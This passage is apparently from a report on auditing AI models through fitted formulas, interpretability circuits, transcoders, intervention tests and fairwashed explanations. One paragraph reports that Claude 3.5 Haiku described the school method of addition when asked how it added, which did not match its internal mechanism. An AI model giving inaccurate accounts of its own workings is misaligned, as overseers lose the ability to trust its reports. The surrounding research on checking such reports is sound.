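When up to three layers were changed, the formulas added almost nothing to the increase in perplexity from compression. Tan and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck was the reduction in dimensions, not the formulas. Most layers show the same pattern when changed on their own. The main exception is the second layer, where compression raised perplexity by about 5 and the formulas raised it by nearly 2,000.

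The first row looks less favourable compared with removing the block. The damage from removal is only 0.565, so the formulas preserved about a fifth of what the block contributed. In the last row, the formulas did only a third as much damage as compression alone. Formulas that closely copied the compressed blocks would have done about as much damage as compression, so these evidently departed from the blocks they were fitted to, in a way that happened to help.

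Perplexity is also a loose test of fidelity. It measures how well a model predicts ordinary text on average, so two models with the same perplexity can give different answers to an unusual prompt. The formulas would not help a reader much, since their 32 variables are unnamed directions in a 1,536-dimensional space.

### Five different laws of gravity

Tan and colleagues designed their particle networks around pairwise forces. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested a network with no such structure built in. They trained a 109-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems. It learned to predict the planets' next positions with an R² above 0.9999.

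Vafa and colleagues then trained the transformer further to output the strength of the gravitational force on a planet. They made the task fairly easy by revealing two correct values from every test system and by testing on situations similar to those in the training data. They drew five random samples of 1,000 predictions and ran PySR on each, with the two masses m₁ and m₂ and the distance r as inputs. Newton's law is F ∝ m₁m₂/r². PySR returned these laws instead:

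| Sample | Fitted law |
|---|---|
| 1 | F ∝ (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) · 1/(1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁)) |
| 3 | F ∝ cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | F ∝ cos(cos(e^(m₂))) |

A similar test on a transformer trained only on pairs of bodies with comparable masses gave yet another law, F ∝ m₁/e^r.

A poor search could also produce nonsense, so Vafa and colleagues ran the same procedure on an "oracle", a simple predictor that is given the true masses, positions and velocities. It bases each prediction on the two most similar training examples. PySR recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions in all five samples, so the search could find the law when the predictions followed it.

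Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it used a different law for each sample. That may be too strong, because they do not report how closely each equation fits the transformer's predictions. PySR returns an equation even if no short formula in m₁, m₂ and r fits well, and in that case the equation may depend on which data points happened to be in the sample. Either way, an auditor who had drawn only the second sample would have had one simple equation and no sign that anything was wrong.

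*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026), a reply, traces the failure to the transformer's design. That transformer divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and had to learn which bins lie next to each other, which it did only roughly. Liu and colleagues trained their own transformers on unbinned coordinates, adding some noise to make the models robust. They then used linear probes, which test whether a weighted sum of a network's internal values reproduces a given quantity.

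The result depended on how many past positions the transformer received. With two, the probes recovered the gravitational force almost perfectly (R² of about 0.999). With 100, they recovered the force less well (about 0.9) but the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly (0.998). The transformer that received 100 positions apparently fitted an ellipse to them and continued the curve, and it made smaller errors than the one that received two.

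A model can thus follow a regular rule that differs from the one the auditor expects. If the transformer that Vafa and colleagues tested also relied on the shape of past orbits, PySR could hardly have found that rule, because it was given only two masses and a distance. An auditor would have the same problem if they gave PySR only an applicant's income and debts when the model relied on the order of past payments.

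### Simplified models on new kinds of case

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested whether simplified models that match the original on familiar cases also match it on new ones. Their simplified models were copies of a small transformer in which one component worked with less information, rather than formulas, but the same question applies to surrogates.

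The transformers learned to close brackets correctly in strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. To pick the right closing bracket, a model has to find the latest bracket that is still open. It does this with attention, which compares lists of numbers attached to each position. Friedman and colleagues simplified these lists in two ways, by keeping only the directions in which they varied most and by sorting them into clusters.

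With as few as four directions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns from the training data. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model's predictions differed considerably from the original's. The simplified model kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket sits at an odd or even depth, but lost finer distinctions that the original needed for unfamiliar strings.

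A third simplification made the model attend to a single earlier position instead of spreading its attention over several. This version matched the original on new patterns too, but not on strings nested more deeply than any in training, where the original was right about 75% of the time and the simplified version did slightly better. A simplified model can therefore make the original look worse or better than it is, and it can match the original on one new kind of case but not on another.

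Friedman and colleagues repeated the experiment with larger transformers that predicted the next character in computer code. They trained the models on Java programs and tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go. Agreement between the simplified and original models was consistently lower in the new languages, but it did not drop noticeably on more deeply nested Java. The largest drop came when the model had to repeat a word from earlier in the program. Simplifying one component that copies such words cut agreement to 75% in Java and to as low as 61% in the other languages.

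These were small models, and Friedman and colleagues simplified only one component at a time. They suggest that fitting the simplification on a wider range of cases might narrow the gap. Some of the gap might remain, because a feature that matters only in rare cases accounts for little of the variation, and methods that preserve the most variation tend to drop it. PySR's default loss has a similar weakness, since it averages over all cases.

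### Readable parts and an unreadable whole

Instead of fitting a formula afterwards, an operator can train a network whose parts are easier to turn into formulas. In an ordinary network, a connection multiplies its input by a number. In a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, each connection applies a curve that the network has learned, and the nodes add up the results:

node j = φ₁ⱼ(x₁) + φ₂ⱼ(x₂) + … + φₙⱼ(xₙ)

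Some versions also have nodes that multiply. Each curve φ depends on a single number, so an analyst can plot it and look for a familiar function with the same shape. The curves are usually splines, made of short polynomial pieces joined smoothly, and can take almost any shape.

Bagrow and Bongard (2026) illustrate a problem with this flexibility in *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, using the function sin(x)/x. A network with a multiplying node could learn one curve for sin(x) and another for 1/x. But many other pairs of curves have the same product, such as sin(x)·e^x and e^(−x)/x, and ordinary training does not favour the simple pair. The standard network predicted the function accurately, but the curves it learned matched no short expression.

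Bagrow and Bongard measure this with symbolic fidelity, the share of a network's active curves that a short formula can reproduce. A curve counts as active if it contributes more than a minimal share of the variation at the node it feeds. The analyst chooses a list of basic functions, the maximum number J of them in a formula, and a tolerance ε. A curve passes if some permitted formula reaches an R² of at least 1 − ε² on the input values that reach it. On sin(x)/x, the standard network scored 0% and their own version, S2KAN, scored 100%. During training, S2KAN adds candidate simple functions to each connection alongside the spline and penalises every term the network keeps.

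They also compared the two on four real prediction tasks. The table gives the medians. The strict test allows one function and a tolerance of 0.01, and the lenient test allows three functions and a tolerance of 0.1.

| Task | Network | R² on test data | Active curves | Strict symbolic fidelity | Lenient symbolic fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise from an aircraft wing | Standard | 0.911 | 30 | 10.5% | 59.6% |
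| | S2KAN | 0.912 | 26 | 22.4% | 91.3% |
| Strength of concrete | Standard | 0.915 | 448 | 0.0% | 83.2% |
| | S2KAN | 0.894 | 61 | 77.8% | 94.4% |
| Output of a power plant | Standard | 0.932 | 25 | 0.0% | 74.5% |
| | S2KAN | 0.937 | 16 | 35.5% | 92.9% |
| Temperature of superconductivity | Standard | 0.696 | 30 | 0.0% | 33.9% |
| | S2KAN | 0.682 | 16 | 19.4% | 65.9% |

(In this table, "active" means that the network has kept the curve switched on, which is a slightly broader definition than the one in the fidelity score.)

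S2KAN scored higher throughout and lost little accuracy. But the scores depend heavily on the settings, and the same standard network trained on the concrete data can score 0% or 83% depending on which are used. A symbolic fidelity figure therefore means little unless its author also states J, ε and the list of functions. Bagrow and Bongard add that the measure can favour S2KAN when this list overlaps with the menu of functions the network had in training. A network that has learned nothing can also score 100%. When S2KAN had too few layers to represent 2·sin(x)·cos(y), it ended up with no active curves, which counts as 100% by convention, and its typical error was about as large as the function's own variation.

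Symbolic fidelity measures whether short formulas fit the parts of a network, not whether one formula reproduces the network's outputs. Bagrow and Bongard warn that the formulas in a network with a perfect score can still combine into a cumbersome expression. The compact model of concrete strength has 61 curves in two layers, so a reader would have to substitute sums of formulas into other formulas to see how an ingredient affects strength.

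The formulas may also hold only over the range of the data. In one model of concrete strength that Bagrow and Bongard examined, the most important branch combines a straight line with two wave-like terms in the logarithm of the concrete's age. Predicted strength rises steadily from day 3 to day 365, as it should, but they note that the wave terms do not guarantee this for older concrete.

### Asking the model for its own weights

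A language model offers a further option, because an auditor can simply ask it how it decides. To check the answer, researchers need a model whose rule they already know. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) describes an experiment that created such models by training a rule into GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two older OpenAI models. The rule was a set of random weights for the features of a choice, such as how much natural light and quiet surroundings matter in a condo. A condo's score is then a weighted sum:

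score = w₁·light + w₂·quiet + …

The models learned from examples to make decisions in line with the weights, including decisions about loans and vacations. Because the weights were random, the models could not have inferred them from what people usually want. When asked how much each feature affected their decisions, the models reported the weights accurately. Further training in explaining their decisions made the reports more accurate, and this improvement carried over to complex decisions that the models had not learned in the experiment.

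The result is encouraging for auditors with query access because it suggests that a model can sometimes supply a usable formula itself. But the experiment used weighted sums over named features, which are easy to put into words. A rule with thresholds or exceptions, like the invented lender's, may be harder to report. An auditor of a deployed system also has no planted weights to compare the answer with, so they would have to test the reported weights like any other surrogate.

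## Experiments on whether a formula matches the computation inside

Researchers have to look inside a model to check whether a formula matches the model's steps as well as its outputs. Arithmetic is a convenient test because the right formula is known and researchers can give a language model as many sums as they like.

### Fitted formulas for addition and multiplication

Tan and colleagues fitted formulas to the arithmetic of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open language model from Meta. They asked it to add or multiply pairs of three-digit numbers, used a program to extract the number from each written reply, and ran PySR on the results. PySR selected these formulas:

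| Task | Correct formula | Selected formula |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | x₀ + x₁ | x₀ + x₁·(1/(x₀ − 70.16) + 1.07 − ε·(1/(sin(x₁) + 0.80) + x₁)) |
| Multiplication | x₀·x₁ | x₁·(x₀ + 1/(1.66 − 31.3·sin(x₀))) |

(The table supplies a plus sign after x₀ in the addition formula, which would otherwise multiply the two numbers. ε stands for a constant much smaller than 1.)

For three-digit numbers, the addition formula is roughly x₀ + x₁·(1.07 − ε·x₁), which is close to x₀ + x₁ only if ε is around 0.0001. Tan and colleagues don't give the value of ε, so a reader cannot use the formula to calculate sums.

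The multiplication formula gives 351,219 for 484 × 726, close to the correct 351,384. But for 132 × 500 its denominator is almost zero, and it gives about −264,000 instead of 66,000. Rounding the constants differently changes the exact figure but doesn't remove the spike near 132. A term like this can lower the average error by fitting a few answers that the model got badly wrong.

The correct formula was among PySR's candidates for both tasks but did not get the best score. Tan and colleagues infer that the model mostly gets the answers right but makes some systematic errors. The result also depends on the scoring rule, since the correct formula could have scored best under a rule that gave more weight to brevity.

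Tan and colleagues fitted their formulas to numbers taken from the model's written replies, so the formulas describe the model's outputs. They call the selected formulas approximations of the computation the model performs, but the experiment did not test whether anything inside the model corresponds to the formulas' terms.

### How other language models add

The sines in both formulas are almost certainly unrelated to the sines and cosines that researchers have found inside language models that do addition. Sine was one of the few functions available to PySR, and sin(x₁) repeats every 6.28 units, whereas the patterns inside the models repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 units.

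Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, three open models with six to eight billion parameters. They used all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, of which the models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% right. The internal values that represent a number a roughly follow the formula

helix(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …], with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

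where C is a table of fitted constants. The first term places the number on a line, and each T adds a dial with T hours. To add 36 and 59 on the 10-hour dial, start at 6 and move on 9 hours, past the top, to 5. This is the last digit of the sum. On the 100-hour dial, the hand ends at 95. Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that the models add in this way, using a method known as the Clock algorithm.

One experiment tested the helix formula on GPT-J by activation patching, which replaces some of a network's internal values during a run. The researchers ran the model on one sum, then on another with a different first number. During the second run, they replaced the internal values for the first number with those from the first sum and measured how much the score of the first sum's answer rose. The actual values raised it by 8.34. Values calculated from the nine-term helix formula raised it by 7.21,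 while those from a nine-term polynomial raised it by only 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no effect, so the formula's flexibility alone does not explain its success.

Kantamneni and Tegmark have evidence that GPT-J's middle layers turn the helices of a and b into the helix of a + b, but they do not know how, and this is the most important part of their account. They suspect that the layers use the identity cos(a + b) = cos(a)·cos(b) − sin(a)·sin(b), but they could not isolate this computation. On three of five other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5, the helix did worse than a generic compression of the same size, which suggests that the models store numbers in other ways too.

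Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, reached a different conclusion about some of the same networks. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the later layers were enough for the model to answer correctly. Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. For example, one is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, this neuron and many others each raise the score of 158 slightly, and together they make it the top answer.

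Nikankin and colleagues sorted 91% of the important neurons into such types. When they switched off all neurons of one type, accuracy on sums that matched that type's pattern fell by an average of 29 points from 95%, more than on other sums. They conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single algorithm, and that periodic patterns are only part of the mechanism.

The two accounts may partly describe the same neurons. A neuron that is active for sums ending in 5 follows a simple rule, and its activity also has a period of 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted periodic formulas to GPT-J's most important neurons, and these formulas preserved about 75% of the performance obtained with the neurons' actual values. Both groups can therefore predict much of what the neurons do, but they disagree about whether there is an algorithm.

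In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers through parallel pathways. One estimates the approximate size of the sum, while another works out its last digit. Some components resembled entries in a lookup table, such as one that responds to numbers ending in 6 and 9 and promotes answers ending in 5. But when the researchers asked Claude how it had added two numbers, it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. That answer did not match the internal evidence, although other models have accurately reported weights from their training.

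All these methods, including the school method, give a + b when they work. An auditor who fitted a + b to a model's answers would have the best possible formula for its outputs but would learn nothing about which method the model used. The models in these studies are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and frontier models may add differently.

### A transcoder that memorised a data point

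Lindsey and colleagues traced the pathways through a transcoder, not directly through Claude's own neurons. A transcoder may compute the same outputs in a different way from the layers it imitates.

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, shows how this can happen in a case where the correct mechanism is known. The note is informal, and Olah calls its results very preliminary. The model takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each, using two units per number:

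|x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

Olah trained transcoders to imitate this model on random inputs between −1 and 1, with some entries set to zero. The transcoders found almost exactly these units. Olah then replaced about 5% of the training inputs with a single point, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). The model treats p like any other input, but the transcoder developed an additional unit for it:

output = p · max(0, λ·(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) − b)

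With λ = 1 and b = 2, the three numbers add up to 3 at p, so the unit has the value 1 and the output is p, which is correct. If one of the three numbers is 1 and the others are 0, the unit stays at 0. Training rewards the transcoder for having few active units, and this unit lets it handle p with one memorised unit instead of three ordinary ones. The ordinary units shifted so that they were inactive at p.

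A new kind of input can reveal the difference, which the outputs at p do not show. Given (2, 2, 2, 0, …), the model returns it unchanged. The memorised unit has the value 4, so the transcoder returns (4, 4, 4, 0, …) if the ordinary units remain inactive.

A small change to p also exposes the problem. Lowering x₁ from 1 to 0.9 reduces only the first output of the model. In the transcoder, the same change reduces the memorised unit to 0.9, which lowers all three outputs. For these three numbers, the model's table of derivatives (its Jacobian) has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, but the memorised unit gives ones in all nine places.

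Olah therefore added a penalty to the training for the squared difference between the two tables:

penalty = ‖J(model) − J(transcoder)‖²

In the example with λ = 1, the six wrong entries make this penalty 6. Calculating the full tables for a large network would take a great deal of computation, so the training instead compares how the model and the transcoder respond to small random changes in the input. With the penalty, the memorised unit disappeared and the ordinary units were only slightly misaligned.

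Even with this repair, a transcoder can imitate the derivatives by using units that have steep slopes but are barely active. Olah also does not expect a perfect match to be desirable in real models, because they spread several features over the same neurons, which blurs the derivatives.

Formulas fitted to outputs can have the same fault. The SLIME formula matched the model for one credit applicant but for few similar ones. Comparing the effects of small changes would have had a good chance of exposing this mismatch.

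### Explanations that skip a step

Olah expects limited damage when a transcoder replaces one layer at a time, because it then has to match the network's state after each layer. A cross-layer transcoder has more freedom because a single feature can read the input to one layer and contribute to the outputs of that layer and every later one.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, uses a hand-built network to demonstrate the problem. The network takes four yes/no inputs, a, b, c and d, and outputs yes if a differs from b and c differs from d. Its first layer compares a with b and c with d, and its second layer checks whether the inputs differ in both pairs.

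The cross-layer transcoder reproduced every output without using any features in the second layer. Four of its first-layer features detected the four combinations that lead to yes, so it had replaced a two-step calculation with a lookup table. An auditor who relied on it would conclude that the comparisons play no part in the final answer, but changing the result of one comparison inside the real network would turn a yes into a no.

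The training encourages this shortcut because it penalises active features but adds little penalty when an active feature contributes to further layers. In a common form of the training, the penalty for one feature with equal outputs to four layers is about twice the penalty for a feature with one output. The penalty for four separate features is four times as large as for one.

The evidence from real language models is less certain. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, whereas a set of single-layer transcoders, also trained together, had similar numbers in every layer. The two kinds also led to different explanations of how Gemma 2, a small Google model, completes a well-known software licence. The single-layer version showed the model using general grammar with some memorised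 corrections, while the cross-layer version showed almost pure memorisation. Nobody knows which explanation is correct for Gemma, so the cross-layer version may be right.

A skipped step could be the one that matters most to an auditor. For example, a lender's model might guess an applicant's ethnicity from their name and postcode and use the guess in its decision. An explanation that skipped the guess would show only that the name and postcode affected the decision.

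### Circuit error and intervention tests

Researchers score such explanations in two main ways. For circuit error, they remove everything from the network except the proposed circuit and run what is left:

circuit error = share of test inputs on which the circuit and the full network give different outputs

A circuit with zero error reproduces the model's behaviour on the inputs used to measure the error. The error score does not test any claim about what each part of the circuit does.

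Researchers can use intervention tests to check whether a formula matches the computation inside a network. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) describe a measure called interchange intervention accuracy in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies an internal quantity from one run into the other, and compares the result with what the explanation predicts. The accuracy is the percentage of these interventions for which the prediction is right.

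An auditor could test whether the invented lender's network stores an adjusted income in a particular group of neurons. Take a non-resident and a district resident who both earn 40,000, where the network accepts the first and refuses the second. The auditor copies the values of those neurons from the non-resident's run into the resident's run. If the explanation is right, the refusal should become an acceptance. If the decision doesn't change, the explanation is wrong about either the quantity or its location.

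These tests are based on causal abstraction, which treats the explanation as a simpler version of the network and requires a way to translate the network's internal values into the explanation's terms. The auditor can run a step of the network and then translate the result, or translate first and then run the explanation's step. If the explanation is right, both orders give the same result, even after an intervention.

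The direction of a swap also determines what it tests. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that restoring a correct value in a damaged run tests whether a component is sufficient for the behaviour, while putting a damaged value into a normal run tests whether the component is necessary.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

An explanation that scores perfectly on these tests may not be the only one that does. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. XOR can be computed in several ways, such as "a or b, and not both" or "a without b, or b without a". The network was small enough for them to list and test every circuit.

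They found 85 circuits with zero error. For each one, they looked for ways to interpret its neurons as logical operations, such as AND and OR, that matched the neurons' values. They found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching the network for places where each might be running. They found 159 mappings with perfect intervention accuracy, after excluding those that were only narrower versions of others. Both algorithms had perfect mappings, so the intervention test could not show which one the network used or where.

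XOR has only four distinct inputs, apart from the random noise the researchers added, so the tests had few ways to expose a wrong explanation. But the problem got worse in larger networks. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced these numbers but did not solve the problem. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

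Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity could not single out one explanation, and they doubt that anyone should reject a completely different account just because it has one more component.

Some of this variety may be harmless. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Every circuit was for copying a word or word fragment from earlier in a sequence, but the fragments ranged from rare to common. The circuits had different connections, yet those from one frequency range generally worked in the others, and a core shared by most ranges preserved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal values between frequency ranges also worked. The circuits appear to be different samples of a single mechanism, so a difference between two circuit diagrams is weak evidence that a model works in two different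 ways.

The same experiments show how much a circuit's score can depend on how it is tested. Many studies keep all the outgoing connections of a circuit's components, including connections outside the circuit. Makou and colleagues found that this inflated a circuit's accuracy by up to 0.85, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) test whether two networks share a method without stating what the method is, so they don't have to choose between explanations. They built 600 networks that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, each using one of six known methods. Four of the methods sort the list and two count its entries. Their measure, which compares the networks' internal values, averaged 0.43 among sorting networks and 0.01 between sorting and counting networks. An auditor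 might use something similar to check whether an updated model still works like the one already audited, without having to explain either.

### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Some researchers reply that it does not matter how many explanations pass, as long as they predict what the model will do and let people control it. Wu and colleagues defend a version of this position against Makelov and colleagues, who argued in 2023 that intervention tests can create illusions. Both sides discuss a tiny network that copies its input through three hidden values. The first and third values (H₁ and H₃) equal the input, the second (H₂) is always zero, and the output is 2·H₂ + H₃.

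Someone might claim that the network stores its input in the sum H₁ + H₂. We can test this by running the network on input 1 and changing the sum to 5, its value for input 5, while keeping the difference H₁ − H₂ the same.

| Run | H₁ | H₂ | H₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1 after the swap | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The output changes to 5, as predicted, and every other swap of this kind also produces the predicted output. But in normal operation H₂ is always zero, H₁ has no effect on the output, and the whole signal passes through H₃. The intervention changed the output by activating a pathway that the network never normally uses.

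Makelov and colleagues call this an illusion, while Wu and colleagues call it a fact about how networks represent information. Wu and colleagues also show that Makelov and colleagues' criterion for illusions would reject H₃, the obviously correct answer. In their view, an explanation is faithful to the extent that it lets people control the model through the quantities it names. They add that a perfect score establishes this only for the interventions performed.

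One more intervention, setting H₃ to zero, separates the two accounts of the copying network. If H₁ + H₂ carried the signal, this would not change the output, but it reduces the output to zero. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter standard along these lines, which requires an explanation to account for all of a network's internal states and give a causal reason for leaving out any component. They do not promise that only one explanation will always meet this standard, and they note that physics has equivalent formulations of mechanics that describe different underlying quantities.

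An auditor who accepts the practical standard can check whether an explanation meets it. If the auditor wants to know whether an applicant would be accepted with 5,000 more in income, any explanation that reliably predicts the answer is good enough. The auditor also does not have to reject a useful formula just because another works equally well.

An auditor who relies on the practical standard can no longer report the formula as the reason for a decision. Suppose a lender's model has two valid explanations, and only one includes a guess at ethnicity. The standard gives no grounds for preferring either, though the difference could decide a discrimination case. An operator could also search through thousands of valid explanations and publish the most flattering one. The auditor should therefore claim only that the formula predicts the model's behaviour under the changes tested.

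### Modular addition

The most complete match between a formula and a computation comes from networks trained on modular addition, which is addition on a clock face. On a clock with 113 hours, 100 + 20 = 7. Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer on this task and worked out how it scores each possible answer c:

score(c) = A₁·cos(2πk₁(a + b − c)/113) + A₂·cos(2πk₂(a + b − c)/113) + …

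The network uses only a few frequencies k. Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer, and because 113 is prime, every cosine is below 1 for any other c, so the correct answer gets the highest score.

Unlike a fitted surrogate, this account also covers intermediate steps. *Assign and Add* (2026) tested a formula for the inputs to individual neurons in another small transformer, where N is the number of hours on the clock:

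cos(2πk·n/N + α) + cos(2πk·m/N + β)

The measured values matched it almost perfectly. A standard identity turns this sum into a product:

2 · cos(πk(n + m)/N + (α + β)/2) · cos(πk(n − m)/N + (α − β)/2)

The first factor already contains n + m, the sum the network needs, but at half the required angle. Yip and colleagues (2024) explained how some networks double the angle. According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, these networks use a version of numerical integration, which calculates the area under a curve by adding up narrow rectangles. The calculation relies on the identity

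∫ max(0, cos(θ − φ)) · cos(2φ) dφ = (2/3) · cos(2θ)

with the integral taken over a full turn. Each neuron has its own angle φ and contributes one rectangle. Together they turn a function of θ into a function of 2θ. This step had looked like an unreadable mass of neurons, but it has a short formula too.

Intervention tests support the account. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) examined models trained on modular addition and subtraction in several artificial languages. It removed all the variation in a layer's values except five periodic components, and the models still solved the task. The tests also showed that the models needed these components.

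Researchers have also used such explanations to prove guarantees. With 113 hours there are only 12,769 pairs of numbers, so anyone can prove a network's accuracy by running every pair. This requires no understanding of the network, but it quickly becomes impossible as the number of inputs grows. Gross and colleagues (2024) looked for shorter proofs for small transformers trained to pick the largest of several numbers. Their proofs used an explanation of the network to limit the errors on many inputs at once. If the explanation leaves something out, the proof has to allow for the worst the missing part could do, and the guaranteed accuracy falls. More faithful explanations gave better guarantees, although many small unexplained errors could add up and weaken the guarantees. Yip and colleagues applied the same approach to the neurons of modular-addition networks.

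A proof like this is stronger than a high score on a sample because it covers every permitted input, including kinds that nobody has tested. But it guarantees only the network's outputs. The explanation helps to build the proof, and a different explanation might support an equally good proof.

Networks trained on the same task can learn different mechanisms. Kantamneni and Tegmark note that some small transformers learn to do modular addition with the Clock algorithm, while others use the Pizza algorithm, which relies on numerical integration. An auditor would therefore need to recheck a formula found in one trained network before applying it to another.

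### Progress with larger models by late 2026

Parts of the account carry over to larger models. The helix formula predicts many of the internal values in models with up to eight billion parameters, but it has gaps and no proven limit on its errors. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) found that Llama uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts such as weekdays and months. Someone who had studied only the small networks might have expected clocks with 7 or 12 hours. Nikankin and colleagues extended their study to a model with 70 billion parameters and found a collection of heuristics with no compact formula.

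In the November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues describe a gap between what models can do and what researchers understand about how they do it. They warn that it may widen as models grow, and list incomplete explanations and the difficulty of scaling up among the field's open problems.

Proofs can be difficult even for small models. A lender's network with 20 inputs may be no larger than the networks trained on modular addition, but modular addition has one regular pattern, which a few cosines capture for every pair of numbers. If the lender's network has also learned irregular exceptions from past cases, a proof must either describe each one, which makes it long, or allow for them all as possible errors, which weakens the guarantee.

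## How an accurate formula can mislead an audit

Most auditors will have neither a proof nor a reliable account of a model's internal steps, so they will have to rely on output fidelity. But many formulas can match the same model's outputs almost equally well while using different inputs and giving different impressions of how the model treats a group.

The invented lender, whose model requires an income of 45,000 in one district and 30,000 elsewhere, shows how much these impressions can differ. Suppose 60% of the 9,800 applicants elsewhere earn more than 30,000. Of the 200 applicants who live in the district, 80 earn less than 30,000, 100 earn between the two thresholds and 20 earn more than 45,000. Suppose also that 190 of these residents rent from a housing association, and that five of the other ten earn between the thresholds. No applicant elsewhere rents from a housing association.

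| Rule for acceptance | Agreement with the model | Accepted elsewhere | Accepted in the district |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 60% | 10% |
| Income above 30,000 | 99% | 60% | 60% |
| Income above 30,000 and not in the district | 99.8% | 60% | 0% |
| Income above 30,000, or above 45,000 for housing-association tenants | 99.95% | 60% | 12.5% |

The shortest formula suggests that the lender treats the district like any other, and the next one suggests that the lender rejects everyone who lives there. The tenancy formula gets the acceptance rates nearly right but uses the wrong input, so a resident who gave up their tenancy because of it would be no more likely to be accepted.

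A high agreement rate guarantees less for a small group than for a large one. If the formula disagrees with the model on a share d of all applicants, and a group makes up a share s of them, the formula's acceptance rate for that group can differ from the model's by up to d/s. With 1% disagreement, the difference can be as large as 50 percentage points for the district, which makes up 2% of applicants, but only two points for a group that makes up half of them.

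### Inputs that stand in for one another

If every resident rented from the housing association, the tenancy formula would agree with the model in every case and still not mention the district. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, prove that an explanation can mislead in this way even with perfect fidelity. They also show when a misleading explanation must exist. Suppose readers object to the use of race. Let e be the disagreement between the model and its best readable explanation, which may mention race. Let r be the disagreement between the model and the best substitute model that does not use race. Finally, let a be the extra disagreement from keeping race out of an explanation of that substitute. Then some explanation without race disagrees with the original model in at most

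e + 2r + a

of all cases. With e at 2% and the other two at 1%, the limit is 5%. An explanation can therefore leave out race and still reach 95% agreement if other inputs reveal race almost completely.

Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, found a related weakness in explanations that measure how strongly a model's output responds to small changes in each input. In their example, a bank's score gives gender a weight of 0.9 and income a weight of 0.1. If tax is always 40% of income, then for every real applicant

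0.9·gender + 0.1·income = 0.9·gender + 0.5·income − tax

Both sides of the equation give the same score, but only one uses tax. Anders and colleagues built a version of the formula in which the weights on income and tax are much larger than the weight on gender. Anyone who ranked the inputs by weight would overlook gender, although it affects real applicants exactly as before. An auditor with query access can still find the effect by changing only the gender on an application.

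Real data often vary in only d independent directions, far fewer than the number of inputs, D. Anders and colleagues also prove that, for any explanation someone might want to show, there is a model that agrees with the original on all real data and produces nearly that explanation. The mean squared error between the two explanations is at most d/D. The proof covers three explanation methods based on a model's derivatives. They also propose keeping only the part of an explanation that concerns changes along the directions in which real data vary, which made the explanations much harder to manipulate.

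### Surrogates that look fairer than the model

In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) tested whether an operator could find a readable rule list that agrees with an unfair model but looks fairer. They trained one random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) to predict which of 32,561 people in US census data earned more than $50,000, and another to predict which of 6,167 offenders in Florida would reoffend within two years. They measured unfairness as the gap between two groups in the share of people who receive a positive prediction. From a large set of candidate rule lists, they kept those with at most half the model's gap and chose the one that agreed with the model most often.

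For income, the chosen rule list agreed with the model for 90.8% of people, but it showed a gap between men and women of 5.8 percentage points, compared with 13 for the model. For reoffending, agreement was 74.8%, and the gap between racial groups was 8 points instead of 17. An auditor should reject the reoffending list on agreement alone, since it differs from the model on about one prediction in four. The income list could pass a casual check. A tool that ranks inputs by their influence put gender second for the income model and last for its rule list.

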